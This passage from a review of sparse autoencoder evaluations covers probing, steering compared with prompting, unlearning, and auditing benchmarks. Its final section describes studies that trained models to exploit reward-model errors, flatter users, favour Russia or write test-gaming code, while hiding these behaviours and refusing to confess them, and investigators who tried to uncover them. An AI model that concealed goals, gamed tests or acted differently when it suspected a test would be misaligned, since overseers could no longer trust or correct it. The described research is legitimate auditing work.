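To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each translation. The latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. If it had been inactive on every French text, all the texts would have tied and the AUC would have been 0.5. The AUC was 0.64, so other things in the French texts must have activated the latent.

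Subhash and Josh had found the same problem with a latent for "control group". The latent had an AUC of 1 in English but was inactive on the Spanish, German and French translations of the phrase. They attributed this to the SAEs' training data, which were mostly English.

Gemma itself may represent the English and French phrases separately, but that could explain only part of the result, because the baselines did much better than SAE probes on the translated texts. The activations must therefore contain information common to the English and translated texts that a linear probe trained only on English can use. The SAE may spread this information over many latents or leave it out of its reconstruction.

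The latent's description was accurate for the texts used to write it, but it did not indicate that the latent worked only in English. Anyone who wanted to use the latent as a detector would have had to test it in every language they cared about.

### Removing irrelevant latents

The SAE probes might also have failed on changed inputs because they relied on latents that were related to the label only by accident. A person can read the latents' descriptions and remove the irrelevant ones, which is an advantage over a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three of the eight tasks where SAE probes did poorly, with language models doing the reading:

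1. They took the eight latents with the largest difference between the two classes.
2. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each.
3. OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The researchers told it how the test inputs would change and asked it to rank accidental patterns lower.
4. They trained probes on the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

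The next table lists the eight latents for "living room", with shortened descriptions. The English scores come from validation data.

| o1's rank | What the description mentions | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
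| 5 | Places and travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Computer systems and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

o1's ranking was useful for the seventh latent, which had the second-best score in English but did worse than guessing in French. But the latent o1 ranked last had the best French score. The researchers write that the ranking roughly matches the French scores. The rank correlation is 0.75 for the first seven latents but only 0.17 for all eight. The researchers suggest the last latent's description may be poor, or the French test set may contain an accidental pattern that this latent detects.

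Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the entailment task. For the third task, recognising whether a historical figure was a politician, Kantamneni and colleagues write in the main text that the AUC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning. It almost certainly fell by that amount, since they go on to conclude that the task needs all eight latents, and both the appendix and the caption of the relevant figure describe pruning as a failure on this task.

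Even when pruning helped, the gains were small. For "living room", the drop from English to French was about 0.37, and pruning recovered 0.024 of it, or roughly 6%. The researchers conclude that the relevant latents themselves did not work on the changed inputs, and that accidental patterns were not the main problem. Pruning also used information about how the inputs would change, which o1 had and the baseline did not. A fair baseline could have used it too, for example by adding translated texts to the training data.

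### How the verdict changed

Subhash and Josh's earlier post, "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", came out of a two-week research sprint and covered just over 60 datasets. They called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, especially when data were scarce or labels unreliable. They later added a note saying that their results had become "substantially more negative" and that SAE probes were not a useful addition.

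In the post, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training-set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. The comparison partly favoured the baselines, because the researchers picked the best of the five by test score. However, they also used test scores to pick the SAE that won most often. This was the widest SAE, with a million latents, but width hardly mattered in the later study.

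These wins are compatible with the later finding of no average gain. As an invented example, suppose SAE probes win on 35% of small datasets and lose on the rest, and each win or loss is 0.03. Someone who used them only on the datasets where they win would gain 0.0105 on average, and someone who used them every time would lose 0.009. A practitioner's average result would fall somewhere in between, and fewer than 34 labelled examples give little evidence about which method will do better. The post reported that both the largest wins and the largest losses occurred with small training sets.

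The results on wrong labels changed more. In the post, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets when 30% of the labels were wrong, and on more than 60% when the share was higher. With 30% wrong labels, the baseline still won or tied on most datasets. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because the labels contain less information as the share of wrong ones approaches half, and two equally good methods would then each win about half the time. The clearest wins also came from the tasks about phrases in a text, which are closely related and so are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tasks.

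In the later study, the share of wrong labels had only a minor effect on how often the SAE probe came out ahead. Since the earlier study, the researchers had switched from a wide SAE to a narrow one, from 100 latents to 128, and to a different penalty on the probe's weights, and they do not determine which change mattered. The penalty is an unlikely cause, because Tillman and Mossing tried both kinds in their own experiments and saw no difference in performance.

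### Limits of the study

Kantamneni and colleagues describe their work as a single data point about the usefulness of SAEs, not a case against the whole approach. They consider probing a better measure than reconstruction error, but still a proxy. They also acknowledge that the SAE probes might have beaten the baselines with more work.

Their most basic reservation is that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage over linear probes. A poor result would then be weak evidence that an SAE had failed to find those concepts. They suggest testing this on models trained to play board games, where researchers know more about what the model should represent. If probes on the true features also failed to beat a linear probe there, sparse probing would be a poor way to judge SAEs. If they beat it easily, the poor results on language models would point to defects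 in current SAEs.

The study also covers only three language models, all from 2024, and compares SAE architectures on one of them, Gemma 2 2B. The researchers skipped the changed-input tests on Llama because of the extra work, so the evidence on translation comes from Gemma alone.

### Later tests of SAE probes

Later studies have not overturned the result, but few of them test it directly. The benchmark is available as a software package, *sae probes*, which collects activations from the language model and the points in the network that a user specifies. The 2026 studies by Deshpande and by Vafaii and colleagues also used 113 probing tasks, but they compared SAE designs with one another, and an SAE that beats other SAEs may still add nothing to a toolkit that already contains a linear probe.

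Smith and colleagues also got a negative result in their study of harmful requests, which also used a Gemma 2 model. Two studies of text classifiers report gains, including one by Gallifant and colleagues, whose baseline probes used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that weak baselines may not fully explain why Gallifant's results differ from those of the 113-dataset study, because nobody has compared the two procedures with the same model, data, classifier and selection of latents.

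The other gain comes from Tillman and Mossing, who found that SAE probes beat probes on raw activations when compute was too limited to prompt the model about each text. This is a practical case, because a company that monitors every conversation may lack the compute for a second pass through the model. But they fitted all their linear probes with ordinary logistic regression, which cannot learn which tokens matter, so an attention-pooled baseline might remove some of this gain too.

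*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) claims that SAEs have strong potential to improve generalisation on images. The text results with changed inputs were the opposite, but a result on images cannot show whether a text probe would work in another language.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a protocol that would improve a replication. For each language model, it tests five SAEs of a standard design and five of a modified one, trained with different seeds. It removes test texts that also appear in the training data, and it reselects latents within each round of cross-validation. It compares the SAE probes with probes on the full activation and, as a control, on 20 randomly chosen active latents.

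The protocol covers only four datasets, on sentiment, emotions and news topics. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, logistic regression had an AUC of 1.000 on two of the news-topic tasks, so such tasks leave no room for improvement. A stronger replication would apply the same precautions to many harder tasks on a newer model and allow attention pooling on both sides of the comparison.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that someone who already knows what they want to predict start with a well-tuned supervised probe and give any SAE method the same number of labels. They see a better case for SAEs when the same set of latents can be used for many questions, or when nobody yet knows what to look for.

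## Steering and unlearning compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An SAE probe takes its inputs from the encoder, whereas steering with an SAE adds or removes a row of the decoder. SAEs could therefore be good for controlling a model even if they are poor for classifying texts. But prompting is a strong alternative to steering, because anyone who wants a chatbot to behave differently can ask it to.

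### How a steering comparison works

Most steering tests have five steps:

1. Choose a concept, such as baseball.
2. Choose a vector. With an SAE, this means finding a latent that matches the concept. Other methods calculate or train a vector from texts with and without the concept.
3. Set the strength by trying several values on a few instructions and keeping the best.
4. Generate answers to other instructions, which usually have nothing to do with the concept.
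5. Score the answers.

Scoring has to account for the damage that steering does. A strong enough edit will make a model mention baseball, but the answer may be gibberish. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o-mini rate each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on whether it relates to the instruction, and on how well it incorporates the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

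Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept scores 0, even though the ordinary average of its ratings (2, 2 and 0) is 1.33.

In one published example, Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with a latent for alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The response scored 1 for fluency, 2 for both the concept and the instruction, and 1.5 overall. In another example, they steered with a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model described Beijing. That response scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

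The judge sometimes makes mistakes. One latent, which Jørgensen and Hansen had matched to the label "training", made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. The judge gave this answer 0 for the concept. Such mistakes could lower the scores of latents more than those of prompts, because a prompt names the concept, while a latent may produce something closely related. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence of bias when they asked students to rate some answers, but the trial was small.

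### What AxBench found

Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. Someone starting with their own concept might not have such a latent.

The methods that learn from examples had up to 144 texts per concept. Half were answers in which GPT-4o-mini had worked in the concept, and half were Gemma's ordinary answers. Generating them cost less than a cent per concept. Besides SAEs, the benchmark included:

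- Difference of means, the common choice of steering vector described earlier.
- The weights of a linear probe, used as a steering vector.
- Two vectors from principal component analysis, one based on activations for texts with the concept (PCA) and one on differences between random pairs of activations (LAT).
- A supervised steering vector, trained to make the example answers more probable.
- ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues that trains one vector to detect the concept and steer towards it.
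- Full fine-tuning, LoRA, and LoReFT, which trains small edits to the activations and leaves the weights alone.
- Prompting, with an instruction that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each concept.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the methods could detect the concept in a text. For prompting, they asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how strongly the concept was present. They tested two versions of SAEs. The ordinary version used the latent whose description had supplied the concept, and the other used the latent that best classified labelled examples.

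The table averages the steering scores over the two layers of each model.

| Method | Detection, mean AUC | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Steering, overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | – | 0.68 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
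| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 |

The SAEs scored poorly at detection mostly because of how the latent was chosen. When labelled examples were used to choose it, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, only 0.025 below difference of means. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so this task hardly required access to the model's activations. A classifier could also do well partly by telling two writers apart, since GPT-4o-mini had written the labelled texts with the concept and Gemma those without it. The test data limited this shortcut by including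 texts in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense.

A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it evidently does not always make the model write about the concept. Choosing the latent with labels did not improve steering. The linear probe is an even clearer example, as it was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs.

Prompting was the best steering method on average, and its lead was much larger on the 9B model. Wu and colleagues also compared each method with SAEs concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win, and prompting had a win rate of 94.5%. SAEs were therefore strictly better on at most 5.5% of the concepts. Adding them to a toolkit that already includes prompting could have raised the average score only slightly, even if the practitioner always knew when to use them.

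Difference of means beat the SAEs by 0.12 to 0.13 at the earlier layer of each model, but by only 0.02 to 0.03 at the later one. Clamping the latent instead of adding its direction lowered the SAEs' mean score to 0.088.

Tuning favoured steering, so it doesn't explain the result. Wu and colleagues selected the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, while prompting used one instruction per concept with no selection.

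The quality of the descriptions is a more serious concern. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions often concern particular words and miss broader ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also describes the concepts as often too fine-grained, and criticises the benchmark for sampling its test prompts instead of designing them for specific concepts. A wrong description hurts the SAE more than the other methods. If a latent described as "terms related to law" really promotes legal citations, the judge will still score the output for law in general. Prompts and trained vectors are based on the description, so they target what the judge scores. AxBench therefore tests SAEs together with their published descriptions, as a practitioner would use them, which may underestimate the latents themselves.

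### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Most descriptions of a latent are based on the texts that activate it, which may reveal little about how it affects the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes a way to check this effect. They first multiply the latent's decoder row by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into scores for the next token, after the usual rescaling. The latent should promote the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

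They then calculate two scores for each latent. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the latent most strongly that are among those 20. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. They take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest and calculate

(1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus the corresponding value without the edit.

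The two scores were rarely high for the same latent. One latent at layer 8 activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost 0. Amplifying it eventually made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High input scores were typical in the first half of the model, and high output scores in the last third.

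Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, removing latents with low output scores. They took the scores for the other methods from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
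| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues call this a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before they removed any latents. At layer 31, the rerun alone accounts for 0.247 of the 0.330 gain. In their own runs, removing latents raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

They suggest that the rerun scored higher because of different instructions or an unstable judge. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, and they averaged each rating over the five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer first. Suppose one answer gets 2 for fluency, 2 for the instruction and 0 for the concept, and another gets 2, 0 and 2. Scored separately, both get 0, but their average ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score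 of 1.2. For the same ratings, averaging first can never lower the result, so the copied baseline scores are at a disadvantage.

The filtered SAEs were also scored only on concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the baselines were scored on all 500 concepts at each layer. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts passed. A fair comparison would score prompting and LoRA on the same concepts as the filtered SAEs.

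The output score is still useful for finding out in advance that a latent is unlikely to work, so that people can use another method. It takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU and needs no labelled examples.

### Steering with several latents

A single latent may be too narrow, because SAEs often split one concept into several similar latents. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, start with latents that differ most between desired and undesired texts. They then add latents with similar decoder rows, giving less weight to the less similar ones.

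They tested this on making text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and controlling how a model handles conflicting information. For detoxification on Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 62.8% without steering, 67.9% with an ordinary difference of means, and 80.8% with one existing method of choosing latents. Adding similar latents raised the last figure to 85.3%. On Gemma 2 2B, adding them made practically no difference with that selection method but raised the success rate from 71.3% to 75.5% with another.

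In AxBench, by contrast, difference of means beat SAEs. The tasks differ, and Liu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose many latents, while AxBench used one latent at a time. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a set of latents can make a better steering vector than difference of means. However, their main comparison doesn't include prompting or fine-tuning, so it can't show whether someone who wants less toxic text should use SAEs.

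*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) aims to steer text towards six levels of thinking used in education, such as understanding and evaluating. It compares finding edits by optimising sparse latents with finding them by optimising dense activations. The sparse method scored higher on five of the six levels on AxBench's scale. Its leads over the dense method reported in the paper's summary are small, from 0.01 to 0.07, so most of the benefit may come from the optimisation rather than the sparsity.

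### Labels from tagged text

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels of real texts. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and predicted a tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold. They scored the predictions against the actual tags using a version of F1 that does not depend on how common a tag is.

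They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score of at least 0.001, then took the 50 best matches from the remaining latent-tag pairs. They steered Gemma 2 9B at two layers, choosing one of 20 strengths for each pair.

On several forums, the average score was about as high as LoRA's score in AxBench, but prompting remained better. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on one layer and seven forums, and the improvement also appeared on the layer and forums they had held out. It did not appear on Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well.

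Jørgensen and Hansen attribute the difference from AxBench to better labels and a separate steering strength for each latent. The second reason is based on a misreading, because they write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues state that they selected the strength for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did select it more carefully, using 15 instructions at a time instead of five. This probably mattered little, because when they tested 100 random latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions, the scores were close to those in AxBench.

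The change of concepts makes the comparison with LoRA harder to interpret. Popular tags such as "dinosaur" or "China" are simpler than many of the concepts in AxBench, and prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts. LoRA might have done so too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train it on the new concepts. They tested prompting and the SAEs on the same concepts and instructions, so that comparison is much more reliable, and prompting scored higher than the SAEs.

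Keeping the 50 best matches also restricts the test to concepts for which the SAE has a good latent. Suppose an SAE scores 0.60 on 50 of 500 concepts and 0.15 on the rest, while another method scores 0.60 on all of them. The methods tie on the 50 selected concepts, but over all 500 the SAE averages 0.195 and the other method 0.60. The selection is fair because Jørgensen and Hansen made it before steering, but the test then shows whether a well-matched latent can steer, not how often someone with a concept in mind will find one.

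The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed when only the rating for the concept was counted. The latents did produce the intended topics, and much of the remaining difference must therefore come from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. A successful edit is evidence that a latent causes what its label describes, which a correlation on a set of texts cannot establish.

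### Trained steering catches up with prompting

Other researchers have improved steering by training vectors specifically to steer. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains an intervention on preferences between answers with and without a concept. RePS greatly reduced the gap between steering and prompting on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

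Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, instead tried to copy what a prompt does to the activations. They take an answer that contains the concept and run the model on it twice, once with the steering prompt and once without. The difference between the activations is the effect of the prompt. They found that prompts change the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore learns how much to add at each token:

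x′ = x + α · λ(x) · v, where λ(x) = max(0, w·x + b)

If w·x + b is negative, the token stays unchanged. The strongest version trains v, w and b at every layer so that the steered activations match those produced by the prompt.

The table shows AxBench scores for concepts from layer 20 of each model. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the methods that imitate a prompt and took the other scores from earlier papers.

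| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| One vector at one layer, trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| One vector at one layer, trained to imitate a prompt | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Token-specific vectors at all layers, trained to imitate a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| LoRA, original training | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA, trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

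The methods that use one vector at one layer make the same kind of edit as an SAE latent, but they scored about 0.9 on the larger model. The SAE latents chosen from descriptions were much worse directions for these concepts than vectors trained on examples, so the SAEs' low scores don't show that adding a single direction is a poor way to steer.

The version with edits at all layers beat prompting on both models, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Its lead on the 9B model is 0.045, and prompting could probably still improve. For example, GPT-4o-mini could write several prompts for each concept and keep the one that scores best on the instructions used to choose steering strengths. The original prompting score seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran that baseline on the 9B model and got 1.079.

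LoRA's scores are less trustworthy as a reference. In AxBench, LoRA did worse on the 9B model than on the 2B model, which suggests the training did not suit the larger model. In a different test on the 2B model, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried several learning rates for LoRA and reports a score of 0.914 over AxBench's 500 concepts. That test used shorter answers and different instructions, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The result is still another reason not to treat a score of about 0.6 as the best LoRA can do. Jørgensen and Hansen's claim that SAEs come close to LoRA depends on using that score as the reference.

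### When prompting is a fair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Prompting is the right baseline for someone who just wants a chatbot to mention baseball, since they don't care why it works. But if the goal is to test whether an SAE has found the model's own representation of baseball, the comparison provides little evidence, because a perfect representation could still steer worse than a prompt. Vectors from other methods are better baselines for that purpose.

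Prompting also has the practical advantage of working through an ordinary chat interface, whereas steering requires access to the model's activations. The prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* averaged 93 tokens, a small overhead for most uses.

Models sometimes fail to follow the instructions in a prompt, especially several at once, and adding steering to the prompt may help. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on instructions about the format of an answer, such as how many sections it should have. Adding their single-layer steering method to the prompt raised the share of instructions that Gemma 2 9B followed from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. For Mistral 7B, the share rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but the coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt would be a useful control, since any second reminder might improve the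 result.

These gains came from trained vectors rather than SAEs, but they still show why a head-to-head comparison of steering and prompting can be misleading. With the same steering method but no prompt, Gemma 2 9B followed only 66.1% of the instructions, so anyone comparing steering and prompting separately would have discarded steering.

Prompting can also be unsuitable for reasons other than its average score:

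- A user may try to override the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte mention such attacks as a reason to study steering.
- The desired change may be hard to put into words. A difference of means needs only examples.
- The prompt may reveal what the experimenter wants to hide. When researchers test how a model behaves if it does not suspect a test, an instruction to ignore the test would give it away. Auditors may therefore need steering even when prompting is better at adding a topic.
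- The model may not have learned to follow instructions.

In most of these cases, fine-tuning is still available, so beating a prompt would not be enough to justify an SAE.

### Removing knowledge and behaviour

AxBench's main test scores methods on adding a concept. Prompting is a weaker baseline for removing one, because an instruction not to reveal something leaves the knowledge in the model. The usual test of unlearning measures accuracy both on questions the model should no longer be able to answer and on questions it should still answer. Researchers need both measurements, because an edit that ruins the whole model also removes the targeted knowledge. They should compare methods at the same level of side effects.

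In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge about biological weapons from two small Gemma models. Editing single sparse autoencoder latents made the models fail some questions on the topic, with few side effects outside biology. Setting latents to zero was ineffective, so they used negative values instead. To remove more topics, they edited several latents at once, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, an existing unlearning method based on fine-tuning.

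The feature splitting that Liu and colleagues describe may explain why zeroing failed. If several latents share a concept, removing one leaves the rest. The SAE's reconstruction error may also contain relevant information, and the usual editing procedure adds that error back.

Sieve, the success mentioned earlier, also involved suppression. Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop a model from using regular expressions in the code it wrote, and they had few labelled examples. Wu and colleagues describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no competing method in the test suppressed the expressions better without doing more damage elsewhere.

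An SAE might do well on this task. Regular expressions have a distinctive form, so an SAE is likely to learn a latent for them, and it needs no labels to do so. Clamping that latent to zero is also selective, because it changes nothing at tokens where the latent is inactive. Subtracting a fixed vector would change the activations at every token, including those in unrelated code. A linear probe could be used to choose where to subtract the vector, but training the probe is harder with few labels. Knowledge of biology is much broader than knowledge of regular expressions, and removing it may require clamping many latents that the model also uses for harmless questions.

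Both studies are from 2024, and later work on suppression has mostly improved trained interventions. Wu, Yu and colleagues used the RePS objective to train interventions that suppress concepts as well as add them. RePS matched an ordinary language-modelling objective on Gemma 2 and did better on the larger Gemma 3 models. It also withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated suppression by prompting. This is direct evidence that prompting is insufficient for suppressing concepts under such attacks, but the vectors came from labelled examples, not from an SAE.

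The detoxification results of Liu and colleagues are more favourable to SAEs, but reducing toxicity does not require a model to forget anything. To update the conclusion about unlearning, researchers would have to compare edits to sets of latents with a well-tuned fine-tuning method, with side effects held equal, and then try to recover the knowledge. SAE edits of this kind leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the edit can recover the knowledge immediately. They could therefore protect a model that a company runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights are public.

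## Testing whether a tool helps an investigator find hidden behaviour

Tests of probing and steering start with a known concept. SAEs might be most useful when the investigator doesn't have one, such as when checking whether a new model has any dangerous behaviours.

An investigator's search for hidden behaviour is hard to score because finding nothing could mean either that the model is harmless or that the investigation failed. Experimenters therefore plant a behaviour in a model without revealing what it is, and measure how often the investigators find it with and without each tool.

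### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind with four human teams. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters, and not to reveal this goal. The teams did not know what was wrong with the model and had different levels of access. They used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Three teams found the hidden goal. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

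The teams combined several tools, so the game could not measure how much each one contributed. Nobody knows whether the successful teams would have won without interpretability. Even the evidence that access to training data helped is weak, because if one of four equally able teams fails for an unrelated reason, there is a one in four chance that it is the team without the data.

The same people can't play the game again, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaces them with an agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps. Researchers can restart an agent from scratch as often as they like. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Much of that gain could come from the extra attempts, since four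 independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴).

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. But the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, and the game contains only one hidden goal.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the approach to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that only returns the answers a test expects. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

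- Transcript training uses 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Document training uses 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4, which describe tests in which it showed the behaviour. The trained model then shows the behaviour when a prompt tells it that it is PRISM-4.

Many of these models described their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers collected these confessions and had another language model rewrite them without the admissions. The weaker form of training against confession fine-tuned the models on the rewritten answers. The stronger form, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two forms of training against confession gives 56 models.

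The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In the baseline, it can only chat with the target model, but it can write system prompts and hold longer conversations. Each of the other 12 configurations adds one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator lists ten guesses, and a language model checks whether any matches the planted behaviour. Each configuration has 16 runs per target model, or 896 in total.

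Seven of the tools work without access to activations:

- Prefilling makes the target's answer begin with words the investigator has chosen.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion makes the target continue a piece of text outside any chat.
- Three further tools do the same things in bulk. An auxiliary language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the investigator receives all the results.
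- Petri, another auditing agent, supplies summaries of 50 conversations it has already held with the target.

The other five read or edit activations. An SAE tool lists the descriptions of active latents. The logit lens turns activations from a middle layer directly into predictions of the next token. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. The last two steer the target with vectors, one computed from honest and dishonest answers and the other from answers whose opening words invite a confession.

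### What the tools added

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without an auxiliary model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. The tools that use activations helped mainly on one type of target. The next table shows this by comparing chat alone with the average of the five tools.

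| Planted with | Confession training | Chat alone | Five tools, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Weaker | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Documents | Stronger | – | 3.5 points lower than chat |
| Transcripts | Stronger | – | 3.8 points lower than chat |

Results varied widely between the tools, which averaged 46.9%. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat on these models, so the other four tools must have beaten chat by about 11 points on average. Activation oracles and confession steering did best, each beating chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

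Text completion with an auxiliary model reached 86.6% on the same document-trained models, and 82.6% on those with stronger confession training. These results may partly reflect how the researchers planted the behaviours, since a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 may produce similar documents when it continues a text. On transcript-trained models with stronger confession training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points.

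As with the probing datasets, the precision of these averages depends mainly on the number of behaviours (only 14), not the number of runs (896). If a tool's gain varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for its average gain on new behaviours would be about ±14 points. The 22.5-point gain from text completion would then be clearly above zero, but the 6.7-point gain from the activation tools would not.

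SAEs had one notable success, with a document-trained model that had weaker confession training and was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed latents about regulation and AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Chance could produce a gain this large in a little under 1% of comparisons between two equally good configurations, or up to five of the 672 pairs of a tool and a model. Luck is a less likely explanation here, though, because the investigator's questions followed from the latents. SAEs were not necessary for the discovery. Activation oracles led to it in 14 runs, and prefilling and text completion with an auxiliary model each did so in 15.

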